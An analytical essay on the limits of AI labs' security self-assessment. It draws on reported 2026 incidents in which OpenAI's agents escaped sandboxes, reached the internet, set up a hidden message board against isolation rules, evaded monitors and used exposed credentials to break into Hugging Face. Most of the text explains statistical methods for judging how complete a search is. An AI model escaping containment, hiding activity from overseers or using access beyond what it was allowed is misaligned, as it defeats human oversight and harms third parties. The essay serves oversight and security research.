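# Can an AI lab show that it has found all its security gaps? The limits of self-assessment and the ways outsiders could check

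## What the claim says and why it is hard to check

Companies that develop advanced AI models (labs, for short) practise self-assessment, which means they search their own computer systems for security flaws and decide for themselves when they have found enough. The practice became a public issue in 2026, after AI agents escaped the test environments in which OpenAI trained and evaluated them and, in July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that can run code and operate other software to carry out a task. OpenAI paused part of its training, searched for flaws, repaired the ones it found and resumed. Outsiders then had to decide how far to trust the search.

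A *gap* is a flaw in software, configuration, monitoring or procedure that allows something the lab meant to prevent. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI uses sandboxes to limit what code a model can run and how it can affect the outside world. *Red-teaming* means attacking one's own system, with people or AI agents, to find its gaps. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes it as deliberately taking the point of view of an opponent or critic. Red-teamers work from a *threat model*, the list of attackers, abilities and routes they assume in their search. Their *stopping rule* is the condition under which they decide they have searched enough.

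### OpenAI's wording in October 2026

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes its work after a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research environments. According to the statement as The Tribune carried it, the agents exploited misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source components. This let them break out of sandboxes, get from one system into another and connect to the live internet. They also managed to exchange messages despite barriers that should have kept them apart. OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. In assessing its defences, OpenAI said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit", but qualified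 this with the words "while concealing their activity from our monitors".

Almost every word narrows that verdict. "Did not find" describes the result of a search, which may have missed something. "A route to the internet" leaves out movement between internal systems. "Trivially" is a matter of degree, and presumably excludes a route that took an agent days of work. The claim also covers only routes that were both easy and undetected, so it would still be true if there were an easy route that set off an alarm or a hidden one that took great effort. The wording is careful, and OpenAI admitted in the same statement that its agents had got out. But readers may remember only that OpenAI "did not find a route to the internet", which is false without the qualifiers.

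OpenAI made no stronger claim in its other statements from these months. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the design of the company's network controls, which were meant to keep any single compromise from opening a way to the internet. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* advised developers to red-team their training systems "to find and close any gaps", as The Indian Express reported, which is an aim. The same paper treats full safety cases (written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use) as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, puts sandboxing alongside model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring, which the company would need less if it were certain that its sandboxes had no gaps.

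The word "all" does appear in connection with a different exercise. Over the summer, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate AI safety, looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that OpenAI has since said it patched all vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though METR had not evaluated this. Here "all" most likely refers to the flaws the two groups reported, but out of context it could be read as every flaw that exists.

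### Three meanings of "all detectable gaps"

Suppose a lab announces, "We found all detectable gaps." A listener might naturally sum up a successful search this way, though OpenAI did not write this sentence. The claim can mean at least three things.

It can be a *bookkeeping claim*, meaning that the lab repaired everything its method flagged. This is nearly true by definition, since a gap gets onto the list only when the method flags it. The only things left to check are whether the lab worked through the whole list and whether the repairs hold. OpenAI's "all vulnerabilities" is probably a claim of this kind.

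The claim can be *bounded*, meaning that the lab found every gap that a specified attacker with specified resources could find. The attacker might be an agent built on a particular model, with the source code, a week of computing time and the goal of reaching an outside server. A second team can partly test this claim by searching with the same resources. If it finds a gap that the lab missed, the lab was wrong. If it finds nothing, the claim becomes somewhat more credible, depending on how good the team is at finding existing gaps.

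Or it can be an *absolute claim* that no gaps remain. No finite search can establish this. Searchers can try only a limited number of attacks on the current system, while the claim also covers attacks that haven't been invented yet and changes that engineers will later make to the software. In a post recommending red-teaming, OpenAI cautioned that no single process can capture every risk.

Let *G* be the set of gaps in the system, *F* the set that the lab found, and *D* the set that a stated search method, with stated effort, would probably reveal. The bookkeeping claim is that the lab repaired every gap in *F*. The bounded claim is that the lab found every detectable gap (*D* ⊆ *F*), and the absolute claim is that it found every gap (*G* ⊆ *F*). The word "detectable" is supposed to refer to *D*, but *D* is undefined until somebody names the method and the effort. A speaker who names neither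 can treat *D* as equal to *F*, which makes the bounded claim trivially true, while a listener may take *D* to be all of *G* and hear the absolute claim.

Suppose a spokesperson makes the announcement to investors and regulators, and most of them take it to mean that no gaps remain. Two months later an agent escapes by a route that nobody had found. The spokesperson replies that this gap was not detectable, because the lab's methods had not detected it. That reply reduces the announcement to the bookkeeping claim, and the spokesperson can repeat it after every later escape, so no event could ever prove the announcement wrong. Listeners can prevent this by asking beforehand, "Detectable by whom, with what, and in how much time?"

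### Why failed attacks do not prove security

This difficulty predates AI labs. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from an asymmetry in computer security: people can observe that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation shows that a system is secure. If a system has no known vulnerabilities, an outside observer can't tell whether it is secure or has vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet.

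Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this using sets. He defines *Y* as the set of all systems (or passwords, or techniques) that will avoid bad outcomes. A bad outcome shows that a system is outside *Y*, but the absence of one never shows that it is inside, because a bad outcome could still happen later. He calls such a set untestable. His example is the claim that someone will guess a six-character password. No period of use without incident can refute that claim, since the guess may not have happened yet. Herley mentions that he has used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

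A single counterexample refutes a lab's claim that it has found all its security gaps, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it. In August OpenAI described how it had hardened and red-teamed its research environments, and about a month later one model with one configuration error showed that a gap remained. Failed attacks still provide some evidence, and statistical methods for searches that find nothing can be used to estimate how much.

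Herley describes ways to make a security claim easier to check. One is to replace *Y* with a set of stated goals, since people can observe whether a system meets them. The claim that meeting the goals is *enough* can still be refuted if an attacker "steps outside" the model, in Herley's phrase, and does something the goals did not cover. Another way is formal proof. A proof can establish that certain failures cannot happen, but it starts from assumptions about what the attacker cannot do, and a successful attack can expose an assumption as false. Both approaches yield a claim that is limited to the threat model. Adding a time limit also helps, because a claim such as "No agent will reach the internet from this environment before 1 January" can pass or fail.

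Such a test depends on somebody noticing the failure. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, which is reasonable for an emptied bank account but less so for an agent that slips out of a sandbox unobserved. A month without detected failures is weaker evidence of security when some activity isn't monitored. CNA reported an estimate by METR and Redwood Research that only about 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring in July, when OpenAI was still expanding the system.

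Herley's main target, though, is people who insist that some measure is *necessary* for security. To refute "without X you are not secure", someone would have to find a secure system that lacks X, but nobody can ever observe that a system is secure. This argument also applies to the lab's critics. No finite search can refute "there must be more gaps", and "no lab is secure without an outside audit" is a necessity claim of the kind Herley describes. The lab's absolute claim could at least be refuted. The better, more modest case for outside checks is that they can produce evidence that a lab's own report cannot.

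### Two kinds of unknown unknown

An *unknown unknown* is a gap that nobody has identified. The phrase covers two situations, and they call for different remedies.

A proofreader can miss individual mistakes of a known kind as well as whole kinds of mistake. After correcting three hundred spelling mistakes in a novel, she may still have missed one. The novel also gives its detective a telephone number that belongs to a real person, who starts getting calls. Nobody caught this because nobody had thought to check for that kind of mistake.

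One outside cyber evaluation of OpenAI's models seems to have had both a familiar flaw that went unnoticed and a risk that nobody had thought of. According to OpenAI, a misconfiguration, one of the most familiar kinds of flaw in computing, connected the test environment to the public internet, although the models had been told they had no access. The test's fictional target also shared its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one. It is unclear whether anyone had considered that risk beforehand, but it looks very much like one that nobody had. The message board that emerged among agents during OpenAI's training runs in the spring and summer of 2026 may be another unforeseen risk. OpenAI meant most of its agents to stay isolated from one another, so it had thought about communication between them in general, but it seems nobody had considered a message board.

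Searching longer with the same checklist finds more security gaps of known kinds, just as a second proofreader finds some of the errors the first one missed. It does very little to find gaps of a kind nobody has thought of. A different checklist helps more, and that usually means different people or a different threat model. Once someone finds a new kind of gap, it goes on the checklist, and later searches can look for others like it.

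### What an outsider cannot see

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in OpenAI's white paper on external red-teaming that who is on the team, how much access it gets and what guidance it receives all shape an exercise. Each of these choices affects what the team can find, but readers of the announcement normally learn only some of these details.

OpenAI disclosed something about the scope of its search, meaning the systems that the searchers examined. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the agents worked on isolated copies of the company's infrastructure, with access to code and configuration details. That access makes the search stronger, but a copy can differ from the original, and a setting that is wrong only in the live system will not show up in it. Scope can also be narrower than outsiders had supposed. In August,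 OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools.

Outsiders can also see part of the threat model in the October case. According to Diario TI, the agents' objectives included reaching an external server and crossing internal security boundaries. An outsider cannot infer from these objectives what nobody asked the agents to try. The attackers were also the models OpenAI had at the time, and a more capable successor may find routes that they could not.

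A lab can more easily state how much effort it spent looking for gaps, and a large figure sounds reassuring. OpenAI reported about 5,000 hours of red-teaming before it released GPT-5 in August 2025. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* (2025) reports that at least three groups claimed to have got past the model's safeguards within a day. Some were security vendors, which have an interest in such findings. Persuading a model to break its content rules also differs from escaping a sandbox. Even so, the 5,000-hour figure did not show how likely the search was to find an existing gap.

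An outsider also needs to know the rule for when to stop searching. Searchers may stop when the budget runs out, when a deadline arrives, or when an agreed stretch of work has produced nothing new, and only the last depends on what they have been finding. OpenAI resumed training 11 days after its pause began. Eleven days of heavy automated searching might be enough, but an outsider who does not know the rule cannot tell whether the searchers were still finding new gaps when training resumed. If a lab tests continuously, as OpenAI said in August that it intended to, the rule that matters in practice is the condition for resuming work.

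Discarded findings are even harder for outsiders to see, and some later turn out to matter. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in an OpenAI product and at first judged useless to attackers. Further analysis showed that they were serious. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or did not act on warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI acknowledged in its own technical report that it could have responded earlier to some of them. An outsider who sees only the confirmed findings cannot check whether the others were rightly dismissed. Weedon made a related complaint that OpenAI, in a public red-teaming contest in 2025, asked for *new* vulnerabilities without making clear which ones it already knew of or whether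 it had dealt with them.

Repairs can also fail or not reach the systems that need them. One flaw that OpenAI's agents found in the autumn was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but released no new version at the time. The correction therefore did not reach people who relied on the released version for months. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that METR and Redwood Research had not verified the fixes to OpenAI's monitoring, so outsiders have only the company's word for them.

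## What a search that finds nothing can prove

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a search that finds nothing should reassure an outsider. Its inputs here are the *prior*, which is the probability before the search that a gap is present, and the *sensitivity* of the search, which is the probability that it reveals a gap if one is present.

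Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a gap remains in a lab's sandbox, and that the lab's search would reveal such a gap 60 per cent of the time. Imagine 100 labs in this position. Fifty have a gap, and their searches find it in 30 cases and miss it in 20. The other fifty have no gap, so their searches find nothing either. Seventy labs therefore report an empty search, and 20 of those seventy have a gap, or about 29 per cent. If the sensitivity were 95 per cent, an empty search would leave only about a 5 per cent chance. For a prior π and a sensitivity *s*, the general formula is

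P(gap | nothing found) = π(1 − *s*) / [π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)].

| Chance of a gap before the search | After an empty search with 60% sensitivity | After an empty search with 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 78% | 31% |

Someone who has just watched agents escape from one of a lab's environments might reasonably start near the bottom row, where even an excellent search leaves considerable doubt. Outsiders can choose their own prior, but the sensitivity depends on the search, and even the lab may not know it. Measuring it requires someone who knows of gaps that the searchers don't, for example because they planted them.

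A second search helps only if it can succeed where the first one failed. If two searches with 60 per cent sensitivity both find nothing, and their misses are unrelated, the 50 per cent prior falls to about 14 per cent. If the same agents search again with the same instructions, they may miss the gap for the same reason, and the figure stays close to the 29 per cent left after one search.

The calculation also changes when a system may have many gaps. Suppose a system has ten, and a search has a 60 per cent chance of revealing each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it reveals none is about one in 10,000, so an empty search is good evidence that the system doesn't have many gaps. But the chance that it reveals all ten is only 0.6 per cent, and raising the sensitivity to 95 per cent increases that chance to only about 60 per cent. A search that finds many flaws, as OpenAI's did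 in the autumn of 2026, has therefore probably missed some unless its sensitivity is very high.

### The rule of three

Since sensitivity is hard to learn, testers often measure how frequently a system fails. Suppose a lab runs an agent in a sandbox *n* times and no run ends in an escape. Let *p* be the chance of an escape in a single run. If the runs are independent and *p* is the same in all of them, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

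*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of at least one escape would have been more than 95 per cent. Statisticians call 3/*n* the *rule of three* and use it, for instance, when a drug trial has produced no side effects.

A test with no escapes in 1,000 runs is still consistent with an escape rate as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 escapes in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, but the test has not shown that. To support a claim of less than one escape in a million runs, the lab would need about three million runs without an escape.

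The rule only limits how often an agent could run into a gap, so it can't show that a lab has found all its gaps. For example, if an agent runs into a certain gap once in 100,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 99% chance of missing it.

The limit also depends on how many escapes the monitors notice. If they would catch three out of four, zero observed escapes in 1,000 runs gives a limit of 0.4 per cent instead of 0.3. This correction assumes that the monitors miss escapes at random. If they miss the ones that agents conceal, even a long record with no observed escapes provides almost no evidence about concealed escapes.

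The assumption that trials are independent is harder to defend. A thousand runs of one model on similar tasks may be more like repeating one trial than running a thousand different ones. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem using the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with an undesirably high probability of failure can still be very likely to pass extensive testing without failing. They proposed limits that account for the assessor's doubts about independence.

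*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives two reasons why unreliable software might pass every test: the test inputs may all have been easy, or the check for failures may have been faulty. The paper also concludes that a few early failures followed by many successes can support more confidence than a record with no failures, because the early failures show that the tests were not all bound to come out the same way. By the same reasoning, a lab that reports a few detected escapes and then a long clean stretch may have a more convincing log than a lab that reports none, provided it ran the same kind of test throughout.

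### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Engineers ran into the limits of testing well before AI labs did. In civil aviation, regulators commonly asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even this requirement leaves a chance of about 10 per cent that at least one such failure occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

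They then asked how much testing would justify believing that a system meets it. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about the rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of another thousand. Getting even odds of a billion clean hours requires observing a billion first, which takes about 114,000 years. A more confident prior shortens the wait, but the added confidence then comes from the prior. In one of their examples, someone who wants even odds of a million clean hours but will test for only a thousand has to more or less believe in the million before testing starts.

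Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA in the same year without using Bayes' rule. They consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means it runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough. Real systems seldom fit this description, partly because somebody must also check whether each answer was right.

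A lab's sandbox may need much less reliability than an aircraft, and a lab can run thousands of agents in parallel, so three million clean runs may be achievable. Littlewood and Strigini would not object in principle. When they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that readers had credited them with fixed numerical limits they had never proposed, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. What testing can show depends on the system and the evidence. They also observed that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that the doubt was now whether engineers can trust the software that runs the tests and the procedure that decides whether the system passed. For an AI lab, the equivalents are the copy of the infrastructure in which the agents search and the monitors that are supposed to register an escape.

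Repairs tend to bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini reproduce test data from a military-style command and control system whose programmers fixed each fault as it caused a failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are rarer and harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

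A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. Attacks that failed before a repair tested a slightly different system, so when a lab says that it searched, repaired and resumed, an outsider should ask how many serious attacks have failed *since the last repair*.

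A lab's track record can give only limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. With no other information, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five successes out of five give 6/7, which leaves a one in seven chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the five earlier systems were sound, though they may have flaws that nobody has found yet.

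### What the findings suggest about the flaws still unseen

The flaws a search finds give some information about the ones it missed. Suppose a lab's searchers file 200 reports that describe only 30 distinct flaws. Of these, 12 appear in one report each, 6 appear in two each, and the other 12 appear in three or more each.

The *Good-Turing estimator*, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that report number 201 will describe a flaw not yet on the list. It divides the number of flaws reported exactly once by the number of reports, which here gives 12/200, or 6 per cent. The reasoning is that any of the 200 reports could have arrived last. It would then have revealed a new flaw only if no other report described the same one, which is true of 12 of the 200. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces the method through the story of Turing and the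 Enigma cipher machine.

The 6 per cent is the chance that the next report is new. It does not mean that 6 per cent of the flaws are missing. To estimate how many there are in total, the statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that also uses the flaws reported twice. With *S* distinct flaws, *f*₁ of them reported once and *f*₂ reported twice, the estimated total is approximately

*S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 30 + 144/12 = 42.

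So at least about 12 flaws remain unseen. The formula gives a minimum because the unseen flaws may be much harder to find than the ones that appeared once, and many very obscure flaws would leave hardly any trace in the reports. Together, the two estimates suggest that each unseen flaw would turn up about once in 200 further reports, so the searchers would have to do roughly the same amount of work again to have a fair chance of finding any particular one.

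Both formulas rely on duplicate reports, which a lab's normal practices may remove. If the searchers record each flaw only once, all 30 flaws look like single sightings and the formulas are useless. The same thing happens if engineers repair each flaw as soon as it is found, because nobody else can then find it. An outsider who wants to make these estimates needs the raw reports from a system that the lab kept unchanged during the search. The isolated copies that OpenAI used in its October work could in principle have served this purpose.

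### Good-Turing in automated software testing

Programmers have tried these ideas on *fuzzing*, a form of automated testing in which one program feeds another huge numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme noticed that fuzzing resembles the work of an ecologist who samples beetles in a rainforest and wants to know how many species she has missed. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats each input as a captured animal and each path that an input takes through the code as a species.

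This solves a problem with searches that find nothing. A fuzzer that has found no vulnerabilities has no single sightings of them to put into the formula, but it has found many paths. If an input that triggers a new vulnerability counts as a new species, the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability can be no greater than the chance that it reveals any new species. Good-Turing estimates the chance of a new species, so its estimate also serves as a ceiling on the chance of finding a vulnerability.

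Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads image files. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours the chance was below one in a million. Chao's formula suggested that AFL had by then covered about 98 per cent of the paths it could ever reach, and Böhme thought a researcher might reasonably stop there. AFL found no crashes during the whole week.

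A tester can use an estimate of this kind to decide, based on results, when to stop searching. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme describe a rule under which testing stops when the estimated chance of discovering anything new falls below a chosen threshold. An outsider can then ask what the threshold was and why the tester chose it.

The estimates can also be unsteady. Böhme's figures at 12 hours imply a total of nearly 6,400 paths, and those at 24 hours imply about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392, more than the total implied at 24 hours. Ten minutes into a run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer would have exercised about 72 per cent of the program's statements five minutes later, but by then it had exercised 83 per cent. He attributes the jump to AFL adapting its search to earlier results. Presumably the fuzzer had reached a part of the program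 that its earlier inputs had given little sign of. Similarly, one new route in a computer network may lead to a group of machines that no searcher has looked at.

Across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, Böhme found the estimates reasonably accurate, and they improved as the number of inputs grew. A later paper, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), argues that the adaptive behaviour of modern fuzzers prevents accurate estimates of how much of a program they can reach. The formulas assume random sampling, but good fuzzers are designed not to sample at random. Studies also disagree on the direction of the error. Several earlier evaluations had found the estimates too low, but *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage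 and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimators often come out too high and can be unstable. It also reports that models describing the pattern of discoveries more closely did not produce better estimates.

Such disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows the right answer for a large real program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, therefore planned to test 12 estimators on artificial programs whose reachable parts are known in advance. For real programs, they proposed checking whether the estimate stays the same, as it should, when the inputs are grouped into longer or shorter stretches of time. An auditor could apply this check to a lab's red-team reports, but the result would probably be less clear because there would be far less data. AFL produced well over 100 million inputs in a day,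 whereas a team of people may produce a few hundred reports in a month.

### Two teams and their overlap

Another method comes from biologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and casting the net again. If a quarter of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. This method, called *capture-recapture*, also works with two teams looking for security flaws.

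Suppose team A finds 20 flaws and team B, working separately on the same system, finds 15, 5 of which are on both lists. Team B found 5 of team A's 20 flaws, so its sensitivity seems to be about 25 per cent. If its 15 flaws are a quarter of the total, the total is about 60, which is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap (20 × 15 / 5). The teams have found 30 distinct flaws, so about 30 remain. An outsider can use the overlap to estimate sensitivity, which Bayes' rule requires, but can't estimate it from the hours spent or the length of the list.

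But the estimate assumes that the teams search independently. Suppose they had trained at the same company, used the same tools, and therefore found 12 of the same flaws. The formula would then give 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams would have found 23 distinct flaws, so only 2 would seem to remain. The search would look almost complete even though they had found fewer flaws than before, because they tended to look in the same places. If the teams instead divide the system between them, their findings will overlap little and the estimate will be too high. Chance also matters when the numbers are this small. With an overlap of 3 the estimate would have been 100, and with 8 it would have been about 38.

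Keeping the teams apart is not enough to make their findings independent. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a related practice, in which separate teams write versions of the same program in the hope that the versions won't fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Experiments with separate teams have found such shared failures. For the same reason, two teams searching for flaws will tend to find the same easy ones and miss the same hard ones. This lowers the capture-recapture estimate of how many flaws exist, which makes the system look safer.

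In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculate how much a system's reliability can depend on whether its parts fail independently. In their example, three versions of a control program run once a second for an hour and vote on each output. Each version fails once in a million executions, and the system fails when at least two versions fail together. If their failures are independent, the chance of a system failure during the hour is about one in 100 million. If they are not, it could be anything from zero to about one in 100. Butler and Finelli add that testing can't easily establish whether the failures are independent, because showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing directly that the system is reliable enough.

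AI agents make this problem worse. A lab can set up a hundred teams of agents in an afternoon, but if all the agents run on the same model, they are likely to share most of their blind spots. A large overlap in the flaws these teams find is therefore poor evidence that few flaws remain. An overlap between agents and human specialists from another organisation, for example, would be stronger evidence, because they search in less similar ways.

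### Attackers, changes and better models

The rule of three limits the average chance of an escape over the runs observed. If agents spent 1,000 runs on ordinary programming tasks and never tried to leave, the 0.3 per cent limit applies only to agents doing those tasks. An agent that sets out to escape can try one route after another and reuse what works, rather than sampling the system at random. If agents can pass messages to each other, as some of OpenAI's did in 2026, one that finds a way out can share it with the others, and the runs are no longer independent.

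A flaw that a lab's own search would rarely find may also be easy for an attacker to find. In Böhme's experiment, the chance of less than one in a million per input applies to inputs that AFL generated. Someone who reads the program's source code may be able to write an input that causes the crash on the first attempt. A flaw that would turn up once in 200 of a lab's reports may be the first thing an outsider with different experience looks for. In capture-recapture terms, an attacker is in effect a third team, and benefits most from the hard flaws that two similar teams both missed.

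The best remedy is to make the search resemble the attack. An outsider learns more about a determined attacker's chances from a hundred failed attempts by determined agents, each with the source code and a week to work, than from a million clean runs of routine work. This is true even though the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of only 3 per cent after a hundred attempts. Bayes' rule still applies because it does not require random sampling, but it does require an estimate of the search's sensitivity to the gaps that *this* attacker could use, which may be well below its sensitivity to gaps in general.

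A search that finds nothing proves less when the system keeps changing. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a rate that varies over time would require even more testing. The software that labs rely on changes constantly. *Raise or Check?* (2026) examines 15 continuously fuzzed open-source projects. Its data contain 968 vulnerability reports over 15,210 project-days, or about one every 16 project-days. The paper proposes extra fuzzing on days when the changes look risky, which makes sense only if earlier clean results do not fully cover the new code. Even the most efficient strategy in its simulations needed about 92 fuzzing sessions for each vulnerability found.

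Capture-recapture works badly when the system changes between searches. If the lab repairs all of team A's 20 flaws before team B starts, team B cannot find any of them, so the overlap is zero and the formula divides by zero. If engineers add new features in the meantime, team B may also find flaws that did not exist when team A searched. Good-Turing and Chao's formula have the same weakness, since the old reports describe a population of flaws that is partly gone. The lab can avoid this by searching a frozen copy, though the results then apply only to that copy.

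The attacker may change even if the system stays the same. A thousand runs without an escape put an upper limit on how often this year's model escapes. Extending that limit to its successor requires an assumption about how much more capable the successor is, which a count of past failures cannot supply. Each improvement in the model enlarges the set of gaps it can detect, even if the software is unchanged, so estimates from the old model's reports cover only the gaps that model could reach. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) makes the corresponding point about fuzzers, which cannot find bugs in code they cannot reach.

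A better model is also better at searching for gaps, so the lab can repeat the search with it and get a more relevant result. But the lab has to run the new model somewhere to do this, and at that point only weaker models have tested the environment that contains it.

### Flaws of a kind nobody has conceived

All these methods count only flaws that the searchers can recognise. In Böhme's experiment, a tool called AddressSanitizer made the program crash whenever an input caused a memory error. If libjpeg-turbo had contained a flaw that decoded pictures wrongly without causing a memory error, AFL could have triggered it a million times without a crash, and nobody would have counted it. An unknown kind of flaw is absent from the data, not merely recorded as a rare species, so the methods have nothing to extrapolate from.

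In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher of science Kyle Stanford examines a similar limit in scientific reasoning. Scientists sometimes accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. This reasoning is sound only if the theories they considered include the true one, or at least all the serious candidates. Stanford argues that historically they often did not, because scientists failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence of their day about equally well and that later scientists accepted. He calls these *unconceived alternatives*.

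One of Stanford's examples is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that the parts of a parent's body give off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and build the corresponding parts of the child. On this view, the parent's body produces the resemblance. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered the possibility that parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. More experiments designed to choose between the theories Darwin had considered could not have supplied the one he had missed.

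A security search has the same structure when searchers list the ways they can think of to escape a sandbox, block the ones that work, and conclude that no way out remains.

Critics of Stanford reply that past failures of imagination need not predict present ones, since science now has far more people, better instruments and more ways to notice mistakes. Labs could make a similar argument with some justification. They get feedback faster than Darwin did, because an escape can reveal a route they missed within days. They can also block routes they haven't thought of. A machine with no network connection is safe from every attack that needs one, including attacks nobody has invented yet. But this assumes the machine really has no connection, and the lab may have overlooked a kind of connection.

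Bayes' rule can account for gaps of kinds that nobody has thought of, but their probability has to be estimated separately. The outsider in the earlier example, who starts with a 50 per cent chance that a gap remains, might assign 40 points of it to known kinds and 10 points to kinds that nobody has thought of. The search has a sensitivity of 95 per cent for known kinds and zero for the rest. When it finds nothing, the chance that a gap remains falls to about 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the simpler calculation. With a perfect search for known kinds, it would still be about 17 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt comes from the 10 points, which the search can't test. The best guide to that number is the record of earlier searches, especially how often the next gap discovered was of a kind that nobody had listed.

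## How the labs' own reviews in 2026 kept finding more

OpenAI searched for problems, fixed what it found and resumed testing before the public knew anything was wrong. On 4 July its agents overloaded an internal service that supplied software to their sandboxes, causing it to fail. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, responders found evidence that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the vulnerable paths. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day agents reached the public internet again through a separate flaw that the responders had not known about, and by 11 July those agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

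The people who left that flaw in place also lacked information that others at OpenAI had. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it did not need to stop. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. The sensitivity of a self-assessment therefore depends partly on whether findings reach the people who decide what to repair and when to restart.

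Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the following day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security team to suspicious activity inside its own research systems. The next day the team found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had preserved, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

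### OpenAI's growing count

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. A week later it added that its continuing review had found "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed credentials on other services. It counted four accounts on four services in connection with Hugging Face, and a few more from other evaluations. It said it had found nothing else of comparable severity or scale.

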